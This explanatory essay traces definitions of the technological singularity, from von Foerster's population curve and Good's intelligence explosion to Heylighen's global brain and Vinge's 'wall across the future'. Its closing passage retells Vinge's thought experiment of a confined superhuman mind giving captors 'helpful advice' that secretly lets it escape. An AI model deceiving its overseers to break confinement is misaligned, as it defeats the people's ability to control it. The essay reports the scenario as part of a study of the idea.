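# Unpredictability as the definition of a singularity: global brains, superhuman minds and the limits of foresight

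## The claim and the ideas it depends on

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history after which the old models of human affairs no longer work. Writers who use the term usually have in mind the arrival of a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. They disagree about what would make that arrival a singularity. Some say it is that technology, or intelligence itself, would grow faster and faster without limit. Others say it is that the people who come before the new mind cannot foresee what it will think, aim at or value. By the second definition, a slow arrival would count as much as a sudden one, as long as nobody could foresee what came after it. The mind could be a machine, an enhanced human, or a collective that humanity and its computers form together.

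Writers tend to hold parts of this view. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and novelist whose essays spread the term, gave unpredictability as the reason for the word, describing things as "completely unknowable" once machines outstrip people. But in an interview that the blogger Socrates (2012) reported in *The Singularity and Schools*, he defined the singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence, then called the name a good one for "vast and unknowable change". For Vinge, unpredictability follows from the singularity and explains its name. The futurist David Wood makes it part of the definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, where he sets four conditions: an unprecedented break in history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a change that takes a decade at most, and outcomes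 that are "practically impossible to foresee".

### What breaks down at a singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. At zero it has no value, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. In *The Socio-technological Singularity*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stresses that differentiation, integration and extrapolation all assume a continuous function, so they don't work at a singularity. He defines a singularity as the point where mathematical modelling breaks down.

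*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to the point where a function breaks down, "usually" because it has shot off towards infinity. A function can also break down while staying finite. The value of sin(1/x) always stays between −1 and 1, but it oscillates faster and faster as x approaches zero, completing about 14 full waves between x = 0.1 and x = 0.01 and about 143 between 0.01 and 0.001. It never settles, so plotting it down to x = 0.001 gives no grounds for choosing one value at zero over another. The prediction-based account of the singularity requires only that a method of projection works up to some point and then gives no answer.

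The other image comes from black holes, which have two features that are easy to confuse. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts infinite density at the centre, which is the singularity itself. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor best known for a growth-based version of the idea, notes in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* that quantum mechanics disallows infinite values, so no point of infinite density exists. The infinity in the equations is a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon lies some way from the centre and is a boundary that light cannot cross outwards. Relativity still describes what a traveller would meet just inside it, but no report from the traveller can reach an astronomer who stays outside.

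Writers on the singularity draw on both the centre and the horizon of a black hole. Vinge compared it to the centre in 1983, while the discussion site LessWrong files his view under the heading "Event Horizon". The claim combines the failure of a theory at the centre with the horizon's boundary, which exists for an observer in a certain place, since a traveller who falls through meets no wall. It does not include an infinite quantity. Heylighen starts from hyperbolic growth but explicitly expects no actual infinity, only a transition to a mode of development under laws "which we cannot as yet guess". He treats the unpredictability as an effect of the transition.

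### The global brain

The new mind could be a network instead of a single machine. Heylighen's *The Global Brain FAQ* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2000) defines the global brain as the emerging intelligent network that all people on the planet form together with the computers and communication links between them. No person, organisation or computer controls it. Its "thought" processes are spread over all its components, much as a brain's are spread over its nerve cells.

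The British writer Peter Russell coined the name "global brain" in the early 1980s, but the idea is older. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces it back through H. G. Wells, who in 1938 imagined a permanent world encyclopaedia open to everyone, to the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who compared society to an organism. Spencer also saw that the comparison failed for consciousness, which sits in one small part of a higher animal's body but is spread through all the members of a society.

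Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed a procedure for the web that copies the way the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when they fire in close succession. When a reader opens two web pages in quick succession, the software adds weight to the link between them, or creates a link if there was none. Each page displays only the links above a minimum weight. Without anyone planning it, the links come to reflect which pages thousands of readers have found related. Something like thinking happens when a program starts from a few pages that suit a reader's interests and passes "activation" along the links, with more going along the heavier ones. The program can arrive at a useful document that contains none of the reader's search words.

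Heylighen calls this set of algorithms the global brain in the narrow sense. In the wide sense, the term covers the community of people who interact through the internet. The difference matters for any claim about goals and values, because the global brain in the wide sense includes people, who have their own goals and values.

Heylighen contrasts the global brain with artificial intelligence, which aims to build an independently intelligent system. Research on the global brain tries instead to enhance the intelligence that individuals and groups already have, starting from the knowledge in their documents and heads. Part of this contrast is out of date, because in 2000 he could describe traditional AI as closed and preprogrammed, but today's language models learn from much of the same human text and act on the same internet. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider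 (2024) accordingly includes AI in the definition. Her global brain is a highly intelligent artificial system that draws on a large share of the internet's content, adapts as an economy or a flock of birds does, and has people, phones and data centres as its nodes. It may pursue its own goals, possibly too opaque for its owners to predict. Unlike Heylighen's version, which has no controller, it may also be controlled by an organisation, in which case she calls it "leashed in".

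On either definition, a global brain differs from a single AI system in that it includes the people who try to predict it, so their forecasts are part of its thinking.

Heylighen links this network to the singularity through the metasystem transition, a concept from the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin. This is the evolution of a new level of control over systems that were previously separate, as when single cells became multicellular organisms. A global brain able to improve its own thinking would be another such transition. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) holds that the superhuman intelligence of the singularity will be distributed across all people and artefacts, not centred in one AI system. In 2011 he wrote that the global brain is a metaphor and that humanity is not yet a superorganism, partly because such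 a collective needs ways to restrain members who take its benefits and contribute nothing.

### Prediction by degrees

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Prediction* opens with a quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, "To predict the future is to perform an operation on the past". A forecaster applies a model to the available data and draws conclusions about something beyond the data. If the model fails, so does the forecast, but it may fail only in part. In 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", such as a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside, where an influence too small for anyone to notice decides which valley the rock falls into. We can still predict that the rock will go downhill, even though we can't predict which valley it will reach.

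Predicting, in the sense used here, means giving some possible futures higher probabilities than others. Suppose Anna is about to order lunch from a menu of ten dishes. A stranger at the next table can only give each dish 10%. A friend who has eaten with her for a year gives 60% to the soup, 20% to the salad and 2.5% to each of the other eight. A minute later, the waiter who has just written down her order is almost certain. How predictable Anna's lunch is therefore depends on what the person predicting it knows. If the friend had to predict a lunch thirty years away, his probabilities would be closer to the stranger's.

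Information theory has a measure for this difference. If someone gave an event probability p, its surprise to them is log₂(1/p) bits, so an event at even odds carries one bit. The stranger gets about 3.3 bits of surprise from every lunch, while the friend, if his percentages are right, averages just under 2. The friend is the better forecaster even though he will sometimes be badly wrong, as when Anna orders the fish.

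The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, applied the same standard to long spans of time. He asked whether a person alive in 1998 could forecast the year 2098 better than an ancestor could have in 1898, using questions such as how many descendants the ancestor would have, how long they would live and what religion most would follow. Hanson argued that a forecaster can do better by putting more probability on what turns out to be the right answer, without ruling anything out for certain. A wider spread of guesses can be an improvement if it reflects possibilities the ancestor never considered.

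That last remark touches on a weakness in the lunch example, which assumes a known menu. Wood expects superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that people cannot currently conceive, so no forecaster's list of possibilities would include them. A careful observer can reserve some probability, say 15%, for "something I have not thought of". This is still a forecast, but it does not help much with planning.

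Every forecaster also has a prediction horizon, the point in time beyond which their forecasts are no better than guesses. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains the usual cause. An exact simulation grows exponentially more complex, and the simplified models that replace it accumulate errors until the errors swamp the forecast. This happens with weather forecasts, whose horizon stays the same distance ahead as time passes. In the claim about new minds, the horizon is the arrival of the mind itself, so people get closer to it over time.

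The unpredictability also depends on who is trying to predict. Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the later world is unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity", which leaves open what people on the other side may know. In a 2008 interview, which David Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that if the transition takes years and people grow more intelligent along the way, the limit on their understanding may become moot.

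The claim of unpredictability comes in two strengths. In its strong form, nothing useful can be known about the later mind before it arrives, so no one can predict it better than a random stranger could. In its weak form, people can know something about it, but less, and with less confidence, than they could about past changes. Vinge asserted both within a few years. His 1995 phrase "completely unknowable" expresses the strong form. In *Singularity*, a message to an email list, Vinge (1998) gave the weak form, writing that superhuman intelligence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

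Understanding an event is different from predicting it, and people can do either without the other. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from their records without knowing what caused them. Geologists can explain an earthquake afterwards even though none of them could have predicted when it would happen.

### Five things to foresee about a mind

A forecast about a mind must also specify what it predicts. Here are five things it could predict, with the questions that the parents of a six-year-old girl might ask about her at forty.

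| What to predict | What it is | The parents' question |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The concepts and theories a mind forms | Which theory will convince her that nobody has yet thought of? |
| Actions | What it does | What will she do on a given Tuesday? |
| Results | The state of the world that its actions bring about | Will she have a home and enough to live on? |
| Goals | The states it tries to bring about | Will she want children, or a career in medicine? |
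| Values | The standards by which it chooses and revises its goals | Will she keep a promise when it costs her something? |

Many parents would predict the results and the values with some confidence. They would be less sure of the goals, because she may revise them several times as she applies the same values to new circumstances. They could say little about the Tuesday except that she will probably go to work. They could not predict the theory at all, because to state it now they would have to think of it themselves.

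Someone's actions can be easier to predict than their values, or harder. If a man takes the 8.10 train every weekday, a fellow passenger can predict what he will do tomorrow almost to the minute without knowing anything about his values. A club chess player facing the world champion knows the champion's goal and can confidently predict the result, but can't name the next move. An event's effects can also be predictable when its timing is not. Wood imagines a nuclear bomb wired to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, so we know what it will do but not when it will go off.

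Two writers who call a future mind unpredictable may be talking about different things. Wood's phrase covers outcomes, and he adds ideas and intentions. Vinge spoke of "things" in general in 1995 and of forms of progress in 1998. The claim at the head of this section is about thoughts, goals and values, and leaves open whether people could foresee the results.

A collective mind's overall trends may also be easier to predict than its particular developments. Heylighen thinks that acceleration and complexity have made most concrete developments impossible to predict, but he observes that aggregate measures such as wealth, life expectancy and the speed of communication have risen with surprising regularity. An observer might extrapolate these trends decades ahead without being able to name the inventions behind them.

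## Singularities defined by growth, from von Neumann to the present

People first spoke of a singularity in history because technological progress was speeding up. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the modern computer, died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute, published in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society in 1958, in which he recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to people's lives. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

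Ulam's account is one sentence long and he wrote it after von Neumann's death, so it is weak evidence. In it, acceleration brings familiar human affairs to an end. He mentions no thinking machine, and he doesn't claim that the later world would be impossible to foresee. The word "essential" is intriguing, though, because it has a technical meaning in mathematics. The singularity of 1/x at zero is called a pole, because the function climbs towards infinity in an orderly way. An essential singularity is less orderly. The function sin(1/x), from the previous section, has one at zero. Once extended to complex numbers, it comes arbitrarily close to every complex value in any region around zero, however small. If von Neumann used the term technically, he had in mind a future with no definite continuation, which is closer to the prediction-based account than to the growth-based one. But "essential"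 is also an everyday word, and Ulam didn't explain it.

### A population curve with an end date

Ulam gave no quantity and no date. In November 1960, the Austrian-American physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot supplied both in a *Science* paper titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate and so form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. Each extra person may make that player stronger, so a larger population should grow faster per head.

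A simple population grows at the rate dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, the growth is exponential. The three authors let a rise with the population, setting a = a₀N^(1/k), and integrated the equation to get N = K/(t₀ − t)^k. At the date t₀ the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. They fitted K, k and t₀ to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, which gave this formula:

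N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. For the middle of 1980, t is 1980.5, so 46.37 years remain. Dividing 179 billion by 46.37^0.99, or 44.6, gives 4.01 billion people. The United Nations figure in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050* is 4.45 billion, so the formula was about 10% too low twenty years after its publication.

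The exact date, 13 November 2026, was showmanship, since the authors put a margin of five and a half years on either side of it. According to NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026), that day would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. But the authors were serious about the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne, with this equation and the population figures of his day, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Forecasters could therefore date this singularity more accurately the closer they came to it. The authors also thought people could avoid it by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

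### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that doesn't

An exponentially growing quantity x obeys dx/dt = kx, so it grows by the same percentage every year. At 1% a year it doubles about every 69 years. It eventually exceeds any limit, but it is finite on any given date.

A hyperbolically growing quantity obeys dx/dt = kx², so its percentage growth rate, kx, rises as x does. Rearranging gives dx/x² = k dt, and integrating both sides gives −1/x = kt plus a constant. The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which x becomes infinite. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.01 per year, T is 100 years away. An exponential quantity that also starts at 1 and grows at 1% a year is hard to tell from it at first, but they soon separate:

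| Years elapsed | Years left | Hyperbolic quantity | Exponential quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 75 | 25 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 87.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 0 | no value | 2.72 |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles every time the remaining time halves. Starting a century before the singularity, its doublings take 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on. These add up to exactly 100 years, so an infinite number of doublings fits into the century. Von Foerster's exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that his curve behaves nearly the same way, with each doubling taking 50.3% of the time left. It passes 2.8 billion people in mid-1960, 5.6 billion late in 1993 and 11.2 billion in mid-2010.

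But why should anything grow in proportion to its own square? Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a 2007 paper on globalisation, takes an explanation from the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. They write T for the level of technology (not a date, as above) and use two equations:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the upper equation, population N grows until it reaches bT, the number of people that the technology can feed. In the lower one, technology improves faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to have ideas. If population stays close to its ceiling, N is roughly bT, so the ceiling rises at b × cNT = cN × bT, or roughly cN². Population rises with the ceiling at about the same rate, so its growth is hyperbolic.

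Korotayev's group accounted for over 99% of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962 with this model. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because many steeply rising curves match a series that grew slowly for two thousand years and then shot up. An end date near 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits von Foerster's data reasonably well, as readers can check with the interactive model in *End of the world in 2026?*.

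### What the population did

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby discussed this trend in a 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's mid-year values with figures from Infoplease, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
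| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |

In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern puts the crossing at about 1993 and notes that the formula had been more accurate than most demographers' forecasts through the 1970s and 1980s. The population was about 8.3 billion when the predicted date arrived. Worldometer's *World Population*, which draws on United Nations estimates, had put it at 8.31 billion in August. Even with the end date moved to 2032, the latest within the margin of error, the formula gives about 33 billion for November 2026.

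Demographers had attacked the paper at once. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes one of them, Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". In fact, the forecast held for about thirty years. Others pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby, but the formula's doubling time only falls below nine months in May 2025, when it already gives 120 billion people. The objection proves that the curve must fail at some point, but not that it would fail in the 1990s.

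The growth rate fell below the formula's before the population itself did. The formula implies growth of about 1.6% a year in 1963, 3.8% in 2000 and 15% in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) shows that the real rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The population stayed ahead of the curve for so long because it was growing faster than the curve in 1963, but the mechanism behind the curve had already stopped working by then. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population had grown mainly because fewer children died. Death rates can only fall so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them.

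### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, described feedback in the growth of intelligence rather than population. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

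Good's argument gives a reason to think that each machine could improve on the last, but it doesn't establish how quickly, and an explosion depends on that speed. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that the first design takes a year, and that design time is inversely proportional to intelligence. The designs then take 1 year, 0.91 years, 0.83 years and so on, and the whole infinite series takes 11 years. This is hyperbolic growth in steps, because smarter machines make larger improvements and make them more often.

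If each design instead takes a full year, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the chips, growth is exponential, and after 11 years the latest machine is about 2.9 times as intelligent as the first. If good ideas run out, so that the improvements shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. All of these scenarios are consistent with Good's premises.

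Ray Kurzweil plots the computing power that $1,000 buys, from the mechanical calculators of 1900 to modern chips, and finds that its doubling time shrank from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by the end. Individual technologies such as the vacuum tube improve more slowly as they near their physical limits, but another technology then takes over and the overall curve stays smooth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he dates the singularity to 2045 and describes it as a period when technological change will be "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be ...".

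Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 because, by his extrapolation, the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. On the same curve, machines match all living human brains in the early 2030s, but he doesn't call that the singularity because it would not yet be a profound expansion of human intelligence. The curve is smooth and never becomes infinite, so his date marks a threshold he chose, and anyone who prefers a lower threshold can get an earlier date from the same data.

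### From a failed curve to an unknowable future

Heylighen's version, unlike Kurzweil's, has an infinity in the mathematics. In the 2007 paper he accepts that population stopped growing hyperbolically in the early 1960s but maintains that the feedback between people and technology continues. Parents with fewer children invest more in each one, people become healthier and better educated, and each can contribute more inventions. He suggests that the hyperbolic growth may have moved from the number of people to "human potential".

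One of his illustrations is the speed of long-distance communication. A courier on horseback with a 10,000-byte letter carried about 0.03 bits per second if the journey took a month. The telegraph carried about 3, the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and a basic modem in 2007 about 60,000, while the best optical fibres carried billions. Speeds doubled roughly every 18 years from the telegraph to the 1960s, then every six years if measured by the modem or every two if measured by the fibre. The growth was faster than exponential either way, but a handful of points is too few to tell whether the curve reaches infinity or only steepens for a while.

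Moving the hyperbola to a new variable also lets the theory survive every failed forecast, because whenever one quantity stops accelerating, a theorist can find another that hasn't stopped yet. Heylighen proposes testing his suggestion by looking for hyperbolic growth in measures of productivity, but the test is useful only if he names the measure before the data come in.

Heylighen lists earlier estimates of the date: 2005 to 2030 for Vinge, 2026 for von Foerster, 2045 for Kurzweil, and 2052, give or take ten years, for Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who extrapolated population, economic and financial data. He concludes that a singularity might come around 2040, "give or take a decade or two". These estimates don't measure the same thing. The 2026 date comes from the population curve that he has just described as broken, Vinge's range comes from a forecast of machine intelligence,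 and Kurzweil's date marks his chosen threshold. Heylighen himself puts little weight on the number. On Principia Cybernetica Web he warned that the date at which a curve reaches infinity can change or disappear depending on the variable and the range of data. One chart he discusses there plots the delay between a discovery and its practical use against the year of first use, and the line reaches zero in 2000. But the first approved treatment based on CRISPR gene editing came in 2023, eleven years after scientists showed how to use the tool.

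Heylighen then draws a claim about foresight from his account of growth. He writes that once the speed of innovation becomes infinite for practical purposes, "every further extrapolation" from our present understanding of evolution, society or technology would become meaningless. He starts from a curve that has no value at a certain date and concludes that nobody can extrapolate past that date by any method.

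The conclusion doesn't follow, partly because the formula x = 1/(k(T − t)) is undefined only at the instant T. In the example with 100 years to go, it gives a value of −100 for year 101. A population or a stock of knowledge can't be negative, so the formula must have stopped describing the world by then. It can fail much earlier. The population formula went wrong decades before the date when it predicted an infinite population, and observers could find this out by counting people.

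Forecasters who use other methods can project population past November 2026. Demographers usually start from the number of people of each age, then apply expected rates of birth and death. United Nations demographers did this in 1958 and projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000. The doomsday formula gives 7.0 billion, and the true figure was 6.1 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 9 billion people in 2039 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, though these projections may be wrong.

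A rule in aerodynamics from the 1920s, named after Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert, produces a similar infinity. It multiplies the pressure on a thin wing by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The factor is 1.67 at M = 0.8 and 7.1 at M = 0.99, and at M = 1 the rule divides by zero. Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in October 1947. The rule left out effects that are small in slower flight but large near the speed of sound. Engineers who included them could calculate what happens below and above that speed.

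Heylighen's conclusion requires a further premise, that every way of forecasting relies on whatever made the curve fail. One possible defense is that forecasts about society depend on which inventions people make, and nobody can list inventions in advance. This is a serious argument, but it would be just as strong if innovation were fast and finite, and a weaker form of it applies to ordinary decades too.

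Heylighen doesn't hold to the strong conclusion himself. At the end of the paper he limits his distrust to "traditional methods of quantitative extrapolation" and hopes that his qualitative picture is a reasonably realistic outline of what is coming. That picture includes the global brain, whose intelligence he says would be beyond anything we can now imagine. He is therefore forecasting the general form of the new mind while denying that we can picture how it thinks.

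### Growth without an infinity

More recent growth-based accounts do not involve infinite growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. It defines AI research effort as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. This effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

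This growth is exponential, so it does not reach infinity at any date, but the arrival would still look sudden. Suppose AI and human research effort are equal at some moment. Two years earlier, AI would have contributed less than 0.2% as much as people did, and one year earlier about 4%. One year after that moment, it would contribute about 24 times as much. The researchers estimate that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit constraints such as power supply, and that better algorithms will add a factor of about 1,000. Together these would give a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is slower than the recent pace of at least tenfold.

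The weakest step in the argument is from effort to progress, because 25 times as many researchers do not produce 25 times as many results if they are all waiting for the same experiment. The Forethought researchers therefore expect the fastest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can get far by reasoning or simulation, and slower gains in drug development and high-energy physics.

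To show what such a decade would be like, they squeeze the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. People think no faster in this story, so they have a tenth of the time to understand each event before the next. The researchers still list what to expect, including new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI and digital beings with a claim to moral consideration, and they leave room for technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

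People can check claims like these because they include dates and quantities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. The time horizon, as measured by the research group METR, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events.

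| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
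| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Nearly all the errors came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. The researchers' forecast was 28 years too late for an event that was less than two years away. Todd had given the mathematics result a 7% chance by December 2027, so its surprise was 3.8 bits on the scale from the previous section, slightly more than the stranger's surprise at Anna's lunch. But leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and events moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought extreme. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

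The record is short and comes from an unusually fast period, and Todd scored himself. The questions also overlap, since whatever makes a model better at mathematics tends to make it better at programming, so five misses are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The questions are all about how much and how soon, not what an AI system will want. Still, like von Foerster's curve, the record shows that forecasters can be badly wrong about growth and find out by how much.

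It also let Todd work out why he had been wrong. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He had also been thinking of progress as points gained, but on an exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

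## Vinge's wall across the future, 1983 to 1993

Todd found his mistakes because he had forecast quantities that he could look up later. Vernor Vinge worried about a time when people would not know what to forecast. Vinge told the magazine Locus in 2001 that the idea came to him during a scientific panel in 1982, where he first used the phrase "technological singularity". He reasoned that if people ever made an intelligence equal to their own, things would soon be very different. The result would be in some sense unknowable, because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

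Every invention so far has come from a human mind. So even a forecaster who can't name the next century's inventions knows that people will make them, out of hunger, greed, curiosity or fear of their neighbours, and can guess how other people will use them. Vinge argued that forecasters would lose this knowledge too once superhuman minds did the inventing.

Vinge published the idea in January 1983 in Omni, an American magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the article, which is about 900 words long, "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a point as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole, and the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". This transition is a singularity because people can't understand what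 lies beyond it, and Vinge gives no curve or growth rate in the lines that introduce the word.

### The science-fiction writer's problem

Vinge's evidence in 1983 came from his own trade. He wrote that the singularity already haunted a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the idea famous, described "an opaque wall across the future" that faced writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. These writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future. Even a story about an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

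An author can write a character who thinks faster than he does, because he can spend a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, or invent the crime before the detective solves it. But he can't give the character an idea that he couldn't have himself. The hero of Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", whom Vinge (2005) describes as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, is within a human author's reach, but a human whose intelligence was raised by the same amount would not be.

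Writers found ways around the wall. Vinge suggested in 1983 that anyone who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His later revision of *Technological Singularity* mentions a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them far from the plot. He used several himself. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters of his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) pass the critical period in suspended time. They emerge to find that everyone else has mysteriously disappeared, according to the Long Now Foundation. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), software never becomes good enough for the singularity to happen.

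The wall that writers described is evidence about writers more than about the future. A novelist needs one detailed course of events with characters readers will care about, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to many rough scenarios. Writers have also been wrong about the future without feeling any wall, as when some in the 1950s imagined starship crews using slide rules. The wall appeared when writers came to believe that superhuman minds were close, so it can't be proof that such minds would be unknowable.

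### Four routes, three of them through people

Vinge presented the 1993 essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Ohio that March. He calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause is the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, which he thought could happen in four ways:

- Researchers could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
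- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between a person and a computer could become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising such machines within thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If nerve cells compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and progress would end in what looked like a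 golden age.

People are part of the new mind on every route except the first. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes under the name "intelligence amplification", which he expected to be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and treating a group that works over a local network as a "combination organism". He thought the internet was advancing fastest of all the projects on his list. He already saw a "group mind" in Usenet, an early system of internet discussion boards, and believed computer systems would collapse under their own complexity without the help administrators gave each other there.

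*The Coming Technological Singularity* departs from the growth-based account: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, Vinge thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He quotes Ulam's recollection of von Neumann and remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. In the Locus interview, Vinge credited von Neumann with the idea that progress would make the future unknowable, which is more than Ulam's sentence contains. Vinge's own reason for thinking the future would be unknowable was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

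### Fast minds and different minds

In arguing with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, Vinge distinguishes two ways a mind can exceed a human one. Drexler thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, able to exchange only limited messages with captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Sooner or later the prisoner would offer "helpful advice" that also let the prisoner escape.

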